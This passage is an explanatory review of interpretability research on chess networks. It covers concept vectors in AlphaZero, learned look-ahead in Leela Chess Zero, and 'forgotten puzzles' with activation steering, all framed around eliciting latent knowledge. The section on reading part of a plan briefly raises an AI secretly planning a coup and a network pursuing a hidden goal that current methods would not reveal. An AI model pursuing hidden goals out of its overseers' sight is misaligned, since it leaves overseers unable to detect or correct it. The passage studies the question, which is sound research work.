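Schut and colleagues first tested the method on labeled concepts. In the preprint, the inequalities held on 99% of test cases for concepts about pieces and on 76% for Stockfish's terms. A random direction would satisfy a single comparison about half the time. The method therefore recovers simple concepts almost perfectly, but is less reliable for composite ones such as king safety. This is a reason for caution about the new concepts, which are presumably at least as complicated as Stockfish's terms and have no labels to check them against.

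The preprint also reports an amplification test, a form of steering that adds a scaled concept vector to the network's activations. This tests whether the network uses the vector's direction to choose moves, which the inequalities alone cannot show. The preprint presents the results only in a graph, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with those in other steering experiments.

### Counting the dimensions of human and machine games

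To decide where in the network to look, the researchers compared the rank of activations from AlphaZero's games with the rank of activations from grandmasters' games. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than the 16,384 activations in layer 19, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

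At layer 19, the last in the main body of the network, AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and the human games 7,857. In the policy layer, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. In two other late layers, the ranks differed by two or not at all. Schut and colleagues concluded that layer 19 and the policy layer might contain concepts that arise in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, so they searched there.

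A simple alternative explanation is that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. The researchers checked this by computing the rank of the network's input, which was 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games. But this rank is a poor measure of variety. With 12 kinds of piece, counting both colours, and 64 squares, there are 736 combinations of piece and square, excluding squares where pawns can't stand. Ranks of about 730 suggest that nearly every piece turned up on nearly every square in both sets. They are little evidence of how unusual the arrangements of pieces were, and later layers respond to arrangements.

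The comparison also can't identify which directions are unique to AlphaZero's games. At layer 19, these games span 412 more directions than the human games, about 5%, but the human games may span some that AlphaZero's do not. A direction also adds to the rank even if the activations barely vary along it. Most importantly, both ranks describe how AlphaZero's network represents positions, so they don't measure what human players understand. A grandmaster may understand an idea without ever having had the chance to play it.

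### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The optimisation produces many vectors that duplicate known concepts or apply to only one position. The first filter keeps only the vectors that can be taught to another agent, with the final AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier training checkpoint as the student.

For each candidate, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the vector satisfies the inequalities. In one prototype, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing on h5 with the rook, since Black's king looks exposed. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

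The student is the latest checkpoint whose top move matches the teacher's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It has therefore learned a good deal of chess but apparently not this concept. The researchers train it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then count how often the two choose the same move on the others. As a control, they train the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

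Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The control also showed that students who trained on the prototypes of one concept improved more on random positions than students who trained on random positions. Some of what they learned must therefore have been useful in chess generally. The prototypes may be better teaching material, perhaps because a clear plan makes the right move easier to learn from. The test shows that a vector selects instructive positions, but it doesn't check whether the student has acquired the vector itself. The researchers could have checked this by looking for a matching direction in the student's activations after training.

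### The novelty score

A teachable idea can already be familiar to every club player. Schut and colleagues tried to exclude such ideas, partly by searching only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The differences between the two versions must have been learned late in training, and Kim notes that both already played at a superhuman level.

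They then gave each concept a novelty score. From the human games they extracted a set of perpendicular directions h₁, h₂, … that describe the activations, and from AlphaZero's games a corresponding set a₁, a₂, …. The score measures how much better the second set can reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each sum uses the first k directions, with the weights β and γ chosen to minimize the error. Suppose v is (0, 1, 0), as in the earlier example, and k is 1. If the human direction is (1, 0, 0), it contributes nothing and the error is 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the smallest possible error is 0.36, so the score is 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

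The score has the same weakness as the rank comparison, because it treats the games people have played as a record of what people know. It is also biased towards AlphaZero. The researchers found the vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games, so directions drawn from those games should reconstruct the vectors better even if the underlying idea is old. They acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complicated chess idea will be related to a familiar one such as a material sacrifice or a long-term weakness. Kim says that Schut, a former professional chess player, checked the concepts that passed the filters by hand to make sure none of them was silly.

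### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They didn't explain any concept in words, because the explanation might have been wrong.

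Each player saw 24 to 32 different puzzles, or 36 to 48 counting the first set twice. The preprint gives the scores as percentages and the journal version gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44% |

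For the fourth player, 7 out of 15 is 47%, while 44% would be 7 out of 16. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle than before.

All four improved, and together they solved 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts, or 0.85 per concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal version describes the average gain as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number gains that match its own counts have a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the average would still be more than two standard errors above zero. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence of a gain. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

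The researchers call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so a slightly easier second set could produce a visible gain. The player who started with no correct answers improved the most and the player with the best starting score improved the least, as would happen if luck had affected the first scores. But that kind of luck wouldn't explain why the whole group improved.

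### A queen sacrifice and a lesson that failed

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves a quiet move that prepares an unconventional sacrifice. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, attacking Black's position and inviting the pawn move h6. It then moved the bishop back to e3, apparently losing time.

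A few moves later AlphaZero, playing White, gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, worth nine points to their six by the usual count. Players who sacrifice a queen usually do so for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero carried on developing its pieces. The pawn on h6 left Black's king so vulnerable that White stood better in a position it would otherwise have been losing.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2 and, in one line, later pushed a pawn to b4 in front of its own king, offering it as a sacrifice to open the position. The grandmaster missed both ideas and, after seeing the solution, called the b4 plan "not natural". He or she solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

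Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what makes the two plans examples of one concept. They suggest that the concept uses tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They also graphed how the new vector relates to vectors for known concepts. The graph connected the new concept to White's space and to recapturing material, which fits plans that gain space or win material back later. This begins to translate the concept into human terms, but a player could not work out what to do in a new position from a list of associations.

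The preprint also describes a concept that did not transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move g4 in one of the concept's puzzles but missed the pawn move a4 in another. The moves are on opposite sides of the board, so seeing one is little help in finding the other without understanding the reason behind both. Kim says there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. But each player had a different set, so a failure means that one person did not improve on four test puzzles, which is weak evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding.

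### Learning the moves and sharing the concept

The published human study has no control group, which is surprising because the test on the student network had the control it needed. Some grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same kind of solutions and for the same length of time. If they had improved as much as the grandmasters who studied the selected concepts, those concepts would have added nothing.

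The players may, for example, have learned to expect strange moves. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero retreats a piece or gives up material for no clear reason, a strong player would look for such moves in the next batch. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that world champions already search for non-obvious ideas routinely. This only partly answers the worry, since the players still had to judge how far these puzzles would depart from normal play. Kim finds the improvement remarkable because coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing. But if teaching them can take that long, it is more likely that the players changed their general approach than that they learned several new concepts from a handful of examples.

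The scoring is a separate problem, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A player who found a different but equally good move would have lost the point. Under the preprint's rule, the right move with the wrong reasoning also counted as wrong. This protects against lucky guesses, but it means that somebody had to judge the players' reasoning. Chess, unlike most fields, offers a way around both problems, since another engine could compare the player's move with AlphaZero's. The researchers could have measured whether the lessons improved the quality of play as well as agreement with AlphaZero.

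Even a clear improvement would not show whether the players and AlphaZero now share a concept. The two players in the Game of Fifteen make the same moves while one adds numbers and the other looks for lines. A grandmaster could likewise predict AlphaZero's moves using a different idea that leads to the same moves in these positions. A more direct test would be to have the grandmaster sort unseen positions by whether they involve the concept, then compare the answers with the vector's scores for the same lines of play. Positions where the concept and a simpler idea lead to different moves would be especially useful.

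The vector may also combine several ideas. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which includes the AlphaZero work, demonstrates this problem in image networks. It uses artificial pictures of coloured and patterned shapes, and derives each concept's vector from labelled examples. When red and triangles appeared together more often, their vectors became entangled, and red then scored as more important for recognising striped triangles on a standard test. Chess ideas also tend to occur together. If AlphaZero often follows a quiet retreat with a sacrifice, a vector fitted to its chosen lines could mix the two, and a person who learned only one would still solve some of the puzzles.

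The method is attractive for ontology identification because it doesn't depend on human labels, which a human simulator could learn to reproduce. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, connects it to Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems and could elicit latent knowledge in the average case. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would also work in the worst case. The AlphaZero study falls short of both goals because the researchers accepted whatever concepts passed their filters, while someone who needs to know whether the diamond is still in the vault has to find that particular concept.

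Independent researchers would find it hard to repeat the study exactly. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But the search for concept vectors needs only a network and its search tree, so researchers could run it on an open program such as Leela Chess Zero and add the control group that the original study lacked.

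## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's policy network

McGrath and colleagues decoded mate threats from AlphaZero, but this did not show whether the network represents future moves or only recognises patterns on the current board. A network that looks ahead represents specific future moves and uses those representations to choose its current move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for such representations in Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network without Leela's tree search, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within a single pass through the network.

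In this research, a move is a turn by one side, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn. Chess players usually count a turn by each side as a single move.

### A transformer with one token per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a vector of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, just as a transformer language model keeps one for each token, or piece of text. Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares i and j, each head computes an attention weight that sets how much information from square j it adds to square i. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total.

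The input encodes which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of chess. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

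This version of Leela was trained to produce in one pass the answers that an earlier model had reached by tree search, which explores future moves. It plays well even without search. A bot that uses only the policy network of a slightly smaller Leela has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The standard network also takes the seven previous positions as input. The researchers fine-tuned it to ignore them, because they planned to alter positions and would have struggled to invent a matching history for each one. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

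### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Leela may not look ahead in every position. To find positions where it probably does, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has only one winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

The researchers discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. Most of these puzzles could probably be solved by recognising a familiar pattern. They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves at least 50%. When Leela fails a puzzle, its look-ahead may follow any of many wrong lines, so the researchers would not know which future moves to look for. Finally, the small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move did not depend on a choice between several good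 replies. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

In one of them, White checks the black king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4.

### Choosing what to corrupt

Activation patching takes activations from a second, "corrupted" position, and the results depend heavily on which position is used. When the researchers used a random position from their dataset, many parts of the network seemed important, so they learned little. They needed a small change to the original position that ruins the winning move for a reason that is hard to see.

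For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if the change cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while barely affecting the small network's probability for that move. It also rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, since these often create a different winning move. Of the remaining candidates, it chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities the least.

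In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6. A piece there would block the rook on h4 from checking the king on h8, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate. A player who did not think ahead to the rook move would have little reason to care about h6.

### The rook's square in the middle layers

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The effects of h6 and g6 are expected because the two positions differ on h6 and the policy head reads the knight's move partly from g6. The effect of h4 is more surprising because White doesn't use that square until the third move.

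The same pattern held on average across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the researchers selected the most important of these squares separately for each puzzle.

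The effect varies a lot around this average. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The researchers looked at some of these and could often explain the missing effect, but he conceded that their explanations might not convince readers.

### From the future square to the present one

If information about the rook's move is on h4, the network has to move it to g6 before it can affect the choice of the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately and found that one, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the knight puzzle means from h4 to g6. The researchers describe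 this as moving information "backward in time".

They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to cut a 50% probability to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The order of the layers fits too, since the third move's square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square dominates after layer 12. But in most puzzles, the log odds fell by less than 1.5 when the single weight was deleted. The network may often use other routes, or it may not need the information.

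Other heads seem to compute what a future move would accomplish. Their weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the conference version of the paper, they say they left out the other pieces partly because queens seem to be handled by the rook and bishop heads together, and pawns move differently when they capture.

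To test the role of these heads, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the knight puzzle, this would block information from h4 in all the rook heads, except for the connection to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but should have trouble detecting that a rook there gives mate.

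This reduced the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The researchers used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that the third move had consequences left to analyse. The 60% figure therefore does not directly apply to short puzzles like the knight sacrifice, which ends with the third move.

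The conference version also reports similar results for the value head, as one would expect if the look-ahead happens in layers shared by the policy and value heads. The network would then use the future moves both to choose a move and to judge who is winning.

### A probe for the third move

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network's activations identify the move. For that, the researchers trained a probe whose form copies the way L12H12 compares two squares. For each square y, it computes the score

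(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

where h_y is the vector of activations on square y, t₁ is the target square of the first move, c is a learned constant, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to 32 numbers. The probe converts the 64 scores into probabilities and picks the most likely target square for the third move. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the moving piece starts. In the knight puzzle, the first probe is given g6 and should pick h4, and the second is given h4 and should pick d4.

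On held-out puzzles, the probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the position alone provides some information about the third move, but far too little to explain the 92%.

Jenner told Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about claims about the network's mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. The interventions did not use the probe's directions, so the two kinds of evidence are separate. Subtracting the direction the probe found often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. The researchers could read the third move and disrupt the use of its square, but they had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela switch to a particular different move.

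Because of the puzzle filter, the best third move in every training example is also the move Leela would play on reaching that position. A probe that decodes the move Leela would play would therefore score the same as one that works out the best move from information in the activations, just as the direct translator and human simulator score the same in the SmartVault example. Positions where Leela would play a bad third move would distinguish the two probes. A researcher could give Leela the position after the first two moves, record its top move, and check whether the probe had predicted that move or the correct one.

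### Sacrifices and selected positions

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% in the original set. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as in the knight puzzle. Such sacrifices are probably hard for the small network to find, so puzzles containing them are more likely to pass the filter.

Most of the effects are similar but weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. L12H12 is an exception. In those puzzles, deleting its one weight from the third move's square to the first move's has a smaller effect than deleting all its other weights. The explanation that this head moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's therefore applies mainly to sacrifices, and the head may do something else in other positions.

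In a LessWrong post also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions than in the selected ones, although he did not measure this systematically. A lot of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions, so look-ahead may account for only a small part of its play.

The study also covers only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner distinguishes look-ahead, which requires representing future moves along some line, from search, which requires comparing several lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it considered one promising line and, when that line failed, fell back on a move that merely looks safe. The researchers identified some of the parts involved but do not know the algorithm. Leela might start from mate on h4 and look for a way to prepare it, or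 it might start from the knight move and work out what could follow.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the evidence does not establish look-ahead. Leela could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the g8 square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as an enemy knight that guards h4. The network would then need information about h4, so interfering with that information would hurt its play even if it never represented the rook move as a future event. On this view, look-ahead and pattern recognition differ mainly in how well they generalise. A network that looks ahead could combine familiar moves into a tactic it had never seen, while a pattern recogniser would need training examples of that tactic.

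Jenner replied that the two are ends of a spectrum. A network could memorise the pattern for these exact squares, then extend it to the mirror image, other files, other pieces and other goals, until the result was close to a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and noted that it uses the same attention heads in a broad range of positions. The probe arguably supports him too, since one pair of matrices links the first move to the third across thousands of puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why unrelated patterns would share an encoding like this.

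The commenter suggested an experiment that could help settle the matter: train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction data only. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict mates with that theme, because it has learned the moves and can assess the final position. Jenner expected a network to succeed on a narrow theme whether or not it looked ahead, because the two tasks would share most of their computation. The test would be more informative with a broad theme, such as all back-rank mates.

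For ontology identification, the disagreement affects how far a match can be trusted. If Leela has a general representation of "the move I will make next turn", a probe for it should work on unfamiliar tactics. If it instead has many specialised patterns that happen to use the same squares, the probe may fail on tactics that were not in the puzzles.

### Later moves and second lines

Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. It also sorts the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle has the label 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares has the label 123, and one in which the player captures on the square where the opponent has just moved has the label 122.

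The effects depend heavily on these patterns. Patching the third move's square matters most in 112 puzzles, less in 123 and least in 122. The same order holds for the fifth move, if the label of the last three moves is what counts:

| Puzzle type | Pattern of the last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the player's target square, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
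| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player moves to that square | Barely visible |

Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line. L12H12 fits this idea because it can also carry information from the fifth move's square back to the first. But the rule has exceptions, including puzzles of type 12334, and some groups contain only slightly more than 50 puzzles. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active when it does not.

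The evidence is weak by the seventh move. Patching its square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe for it does only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the move Leela is about to make and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth turn. The 2,200 puzzles used for this part were also chosen with a looser filter, which allowed the weak network to give the first move a probability of up to 20%.

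A probe can read the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) from the activations, but patching their squares has no large direct effect in any type of puzzle where those squares are distinct. The reason is unclear. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move look any worse. For example, a knight sacrifice is still attractive if the opponent doesn't take the knight.

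To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and high probability to the moves that followed either one. Neither line could end in mate, and the two lines had to have different important squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line.

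This is good evidence that Leela represents the continuations of two lines in the same pass, which Jenner and colleagues had not shown. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that makes the first line less attractive makes the second more likely. L12H12 also seemed to process the two lines independently.

An informal experiment that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing a comparison between lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers interfered with one of them. Its evaluation dropped only when they interfered with both, and by more than the two separate effects would suggest. A network that took the better of two lines would behave this way, but the researchers never tested for the effect on a large set of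 puzzles.

Leela can represent a line without playing it. In one of Cruz's hand-built puzzles, Leela chose neither of two mates in two, yet L12H12 still attended weakly to the squares of both. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats Jenner's analyses on puzzles where the right move emerges in Leela's middle layers but is not its final choice. Cruz acknowledges that the new experiments cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Researchers have also studied this question in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

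### Reading part of a plan

The rook's move to h4 is part of a plan, since it will happen only if White plays the knight move first, whereas the bishop pair is a fact about the current board. Someone who wanted to question a planning agent would need access to concepts like the rook's move, because a question such as "What will you do after the guard leaves?" is about what the agent intends to do rather than the current state of the vault.

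Leela's architecture made this concept much easier to find because it, in effect, supplied part of the translation between the human ontology and the network's. Jenner and his colleagues first considered probing for future board positions, but they did not know how to write the labels. The network might represent only the most likely future board, several boards with their probabilities, or a separate board for each possible first move, and a linear probe could succeed with one of these descriptions and fail with another. They avoided this problem by looking for a move on its target square. Leela's designers had divided its activations into 64 squares and made the policy head read moves from those squares, so the researchers already had a good guess about where a future move might be represented.

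The researchers also knew what to look for, because stronger engines could supply the correct line for each puzzle and the filter selected positions where Leela was probably considering that line. With an AI that acts in the real world, researchers would have neither a fixed set of squares nor a reliable list of the reasons behind its past actions. One reader of Jenner's post hoped that similar methods could reveal whether a future AI was planning a coup. Jenner thought this was some way off even for chess. He wrote that if Leela were pursuing another goal that usually coincides with winning, the results so far would probably not have revealed it.

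## Puzzles Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela gets right. In some other puzzles, the correct move is Leela's top choice in an earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek call these "forgotten puzzles" in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). They found signs of look-ahead in most of them, which suggests that a network can work out a good plan and then play a different move.

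### A move preference from every layer

The researchers first used the logit lens to see which move ranks highest after each layer. This method, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, skips the later layers and feeds an earlier layer's activations into the network's output head. It can work because each layer adds its result to a running vector, so activations at different depths have roughly the same format. In Leela, it gives move probabilities for the input to the first layer and after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

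The standard lens doesn't fit Leela. Most language models leave the running vector as it is between layers, but Leela normalises it after every step:

h ← Norm(αh + f(h))

Here h is the vector for one square, f(h) is the result of the step, and α is a constant of about 2.34. Norm shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. If the researchers skipped the later layers altogether, the vector would reach the policy head without these rescalings and so in the wrong form.

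Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the later layers but set f(h) to zero in them and drop the added constants, so those layers rescale the vector without adding new information about the position. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Training a translator for each layer instead would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to find, because such translators learn to reproduce the final output.

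They then turned each layer into a player that always makes the lens's top move, and ran a tournament. Playing strength rose in three phases:

| Phase | Layers | Elo at the start | Elo at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Input to layer 5 | 351 | 993 |
| Middle | Layers 6 to 10 | 997 | 1,082 |
| Late | Layer 11 to the full network | 1,117 | 2,268 |

The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so it makes Leela a much stronger player overall, regardless of its effect on forgotten puzzles. The lens may understate the earlier layers' strength, because training fitted the policy head only to the final layer's activations.

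### A queen sacrifice that loses its lead

In one forgotten puzzle, Black has a queen on a1, rooks on a2 and a8, and a knight on c4. Black can force mate in two by capturing on b1 with the queen, giving check. White's king recaptures, and the rook on a2 moves to a1, giving mate with the other rook protecting it. The lens gives these probabilities for Black's first move:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
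|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes b1 (correct) | 62.9% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Pawn to b5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 26.6% | 33.6% | 8.9% | 36.1% |
| Any of three captures on b2 | 29.3% | 79.1% | 39.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The correct move probably scores high at layer 0 because it is a capture, and the early layers give high probabilities to captures in general, not because Leela has found the mate. By layer 12, the three captures on b2 have almost no probability while the queen sacrifice is still likely, so the network now distinguishes between them. The sacrifice is the most probable move from layer 8 to layer 13, after which a pawn move that defends the knight narrowly overtakes it.

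The pawn move leaves Black about four pawns worse off, according to Stockfish. When the researchers gave Leela the position after the pawn move, its own value head put Black's chance of losing at 99.4%. After the queen sacrifice, it put Black's chance of winning at 99.3%.

For the look-ahead tests, Sandmann and colleagues applied a filter much like Jenner's to the Lichess puzzles. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which Leela misses the first move but would find the later ones, and 23,601 that it solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting value at some point. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks.

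A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct move ranks first at any earlier layer. At layer 13, the correct move still ranks first in only about 44% of the forgotten puzzles. In some of the others, it may have ranked first earlier only because it was a capture, which the early layers prefer.

### What the value head knows

Leela's value head gives the higher score to the position after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but it does so only after the researchers have played that move. In the puzzle position itself, it puts the average chance of winning at 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. The value head therefore agrees with the policy head when Leela has to choose a move, so the 97.0% figure doesn't show that one part of the network has the answer and another part ignores it.

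The low figure makes sense if the value head predicts how the game will go given the way Leela plays. In that case, the value of a position s should be close to the average value of the positions that follow it, weighted by the policy's move probabilities:

V(s) ≈ Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m)

In forgotten puzzles, Leela gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%, so this move contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% read directly from the value head. The value head's output is closer to "a player like Leela will win from here", which takes Leela's own mistakes into account, so matching it to "this position is winning" would pick the wrong concept.

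### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests. Patching the third move's target square again had a large effect in the middle and late layers, though the effect faded after layer 11. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this criterion.

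A single attention weight in L12H12 links the third move's square to the first move's. Deleting it reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in Jenner's solved puzzles. In another mate in two, the correct move has a probability of 88% at layer 12 but 5.8% at the output, and deleting this weight cuts the output probability to 1.0%. Sandmann and colleagues also tested four other heads from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Two, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved like L12H12, while the other two had no visible effect.

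On puzzles that Leela solved in its middle layers and then got wrong, probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles it got right. Part of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the puzzles Leela got wrong.

These tests show that look-ahead is present, but not that it caused Leela to rank the correct move first. To check this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Deleting the L12H12 weight cost the correct move its first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they deleted all the head's other weights. Also deleting the matching weight in L13H3 raised the figure to 44.4%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can reach the first move's square by other routes.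 Their conclusion that look-ahead "operates normally" is reasonable for many forgotten puzzles, but for more than half of these 2,068, the test doesn't show that the earlier preference for the correct move depended on look-ahead.

### Steering against caution

If look-ahead still works, something else must lower the correct move's ranking. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

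They then steered the network against this caution. For each concept and layer, they computed the direction v in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for the concept, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games. They added a multiple of it to the activations on all 64 squares:

h′ = h + s · n · v

Here v has length 1, n is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and s sets the strength. The best setting used layer 13 and the term for the opponent's threats, with s = −0.5. This makes Leela give less weight to reducing those threats, but the change is large, at half the average length of the activations it modifies.

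In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously got wrong, but failed on 129 others, about 1.5% of those it had solved before. The researchers then excluded 53 forgotten puzzles that were also in the general set and applied the same setting to the rest, of which Leela solved 71.7%.

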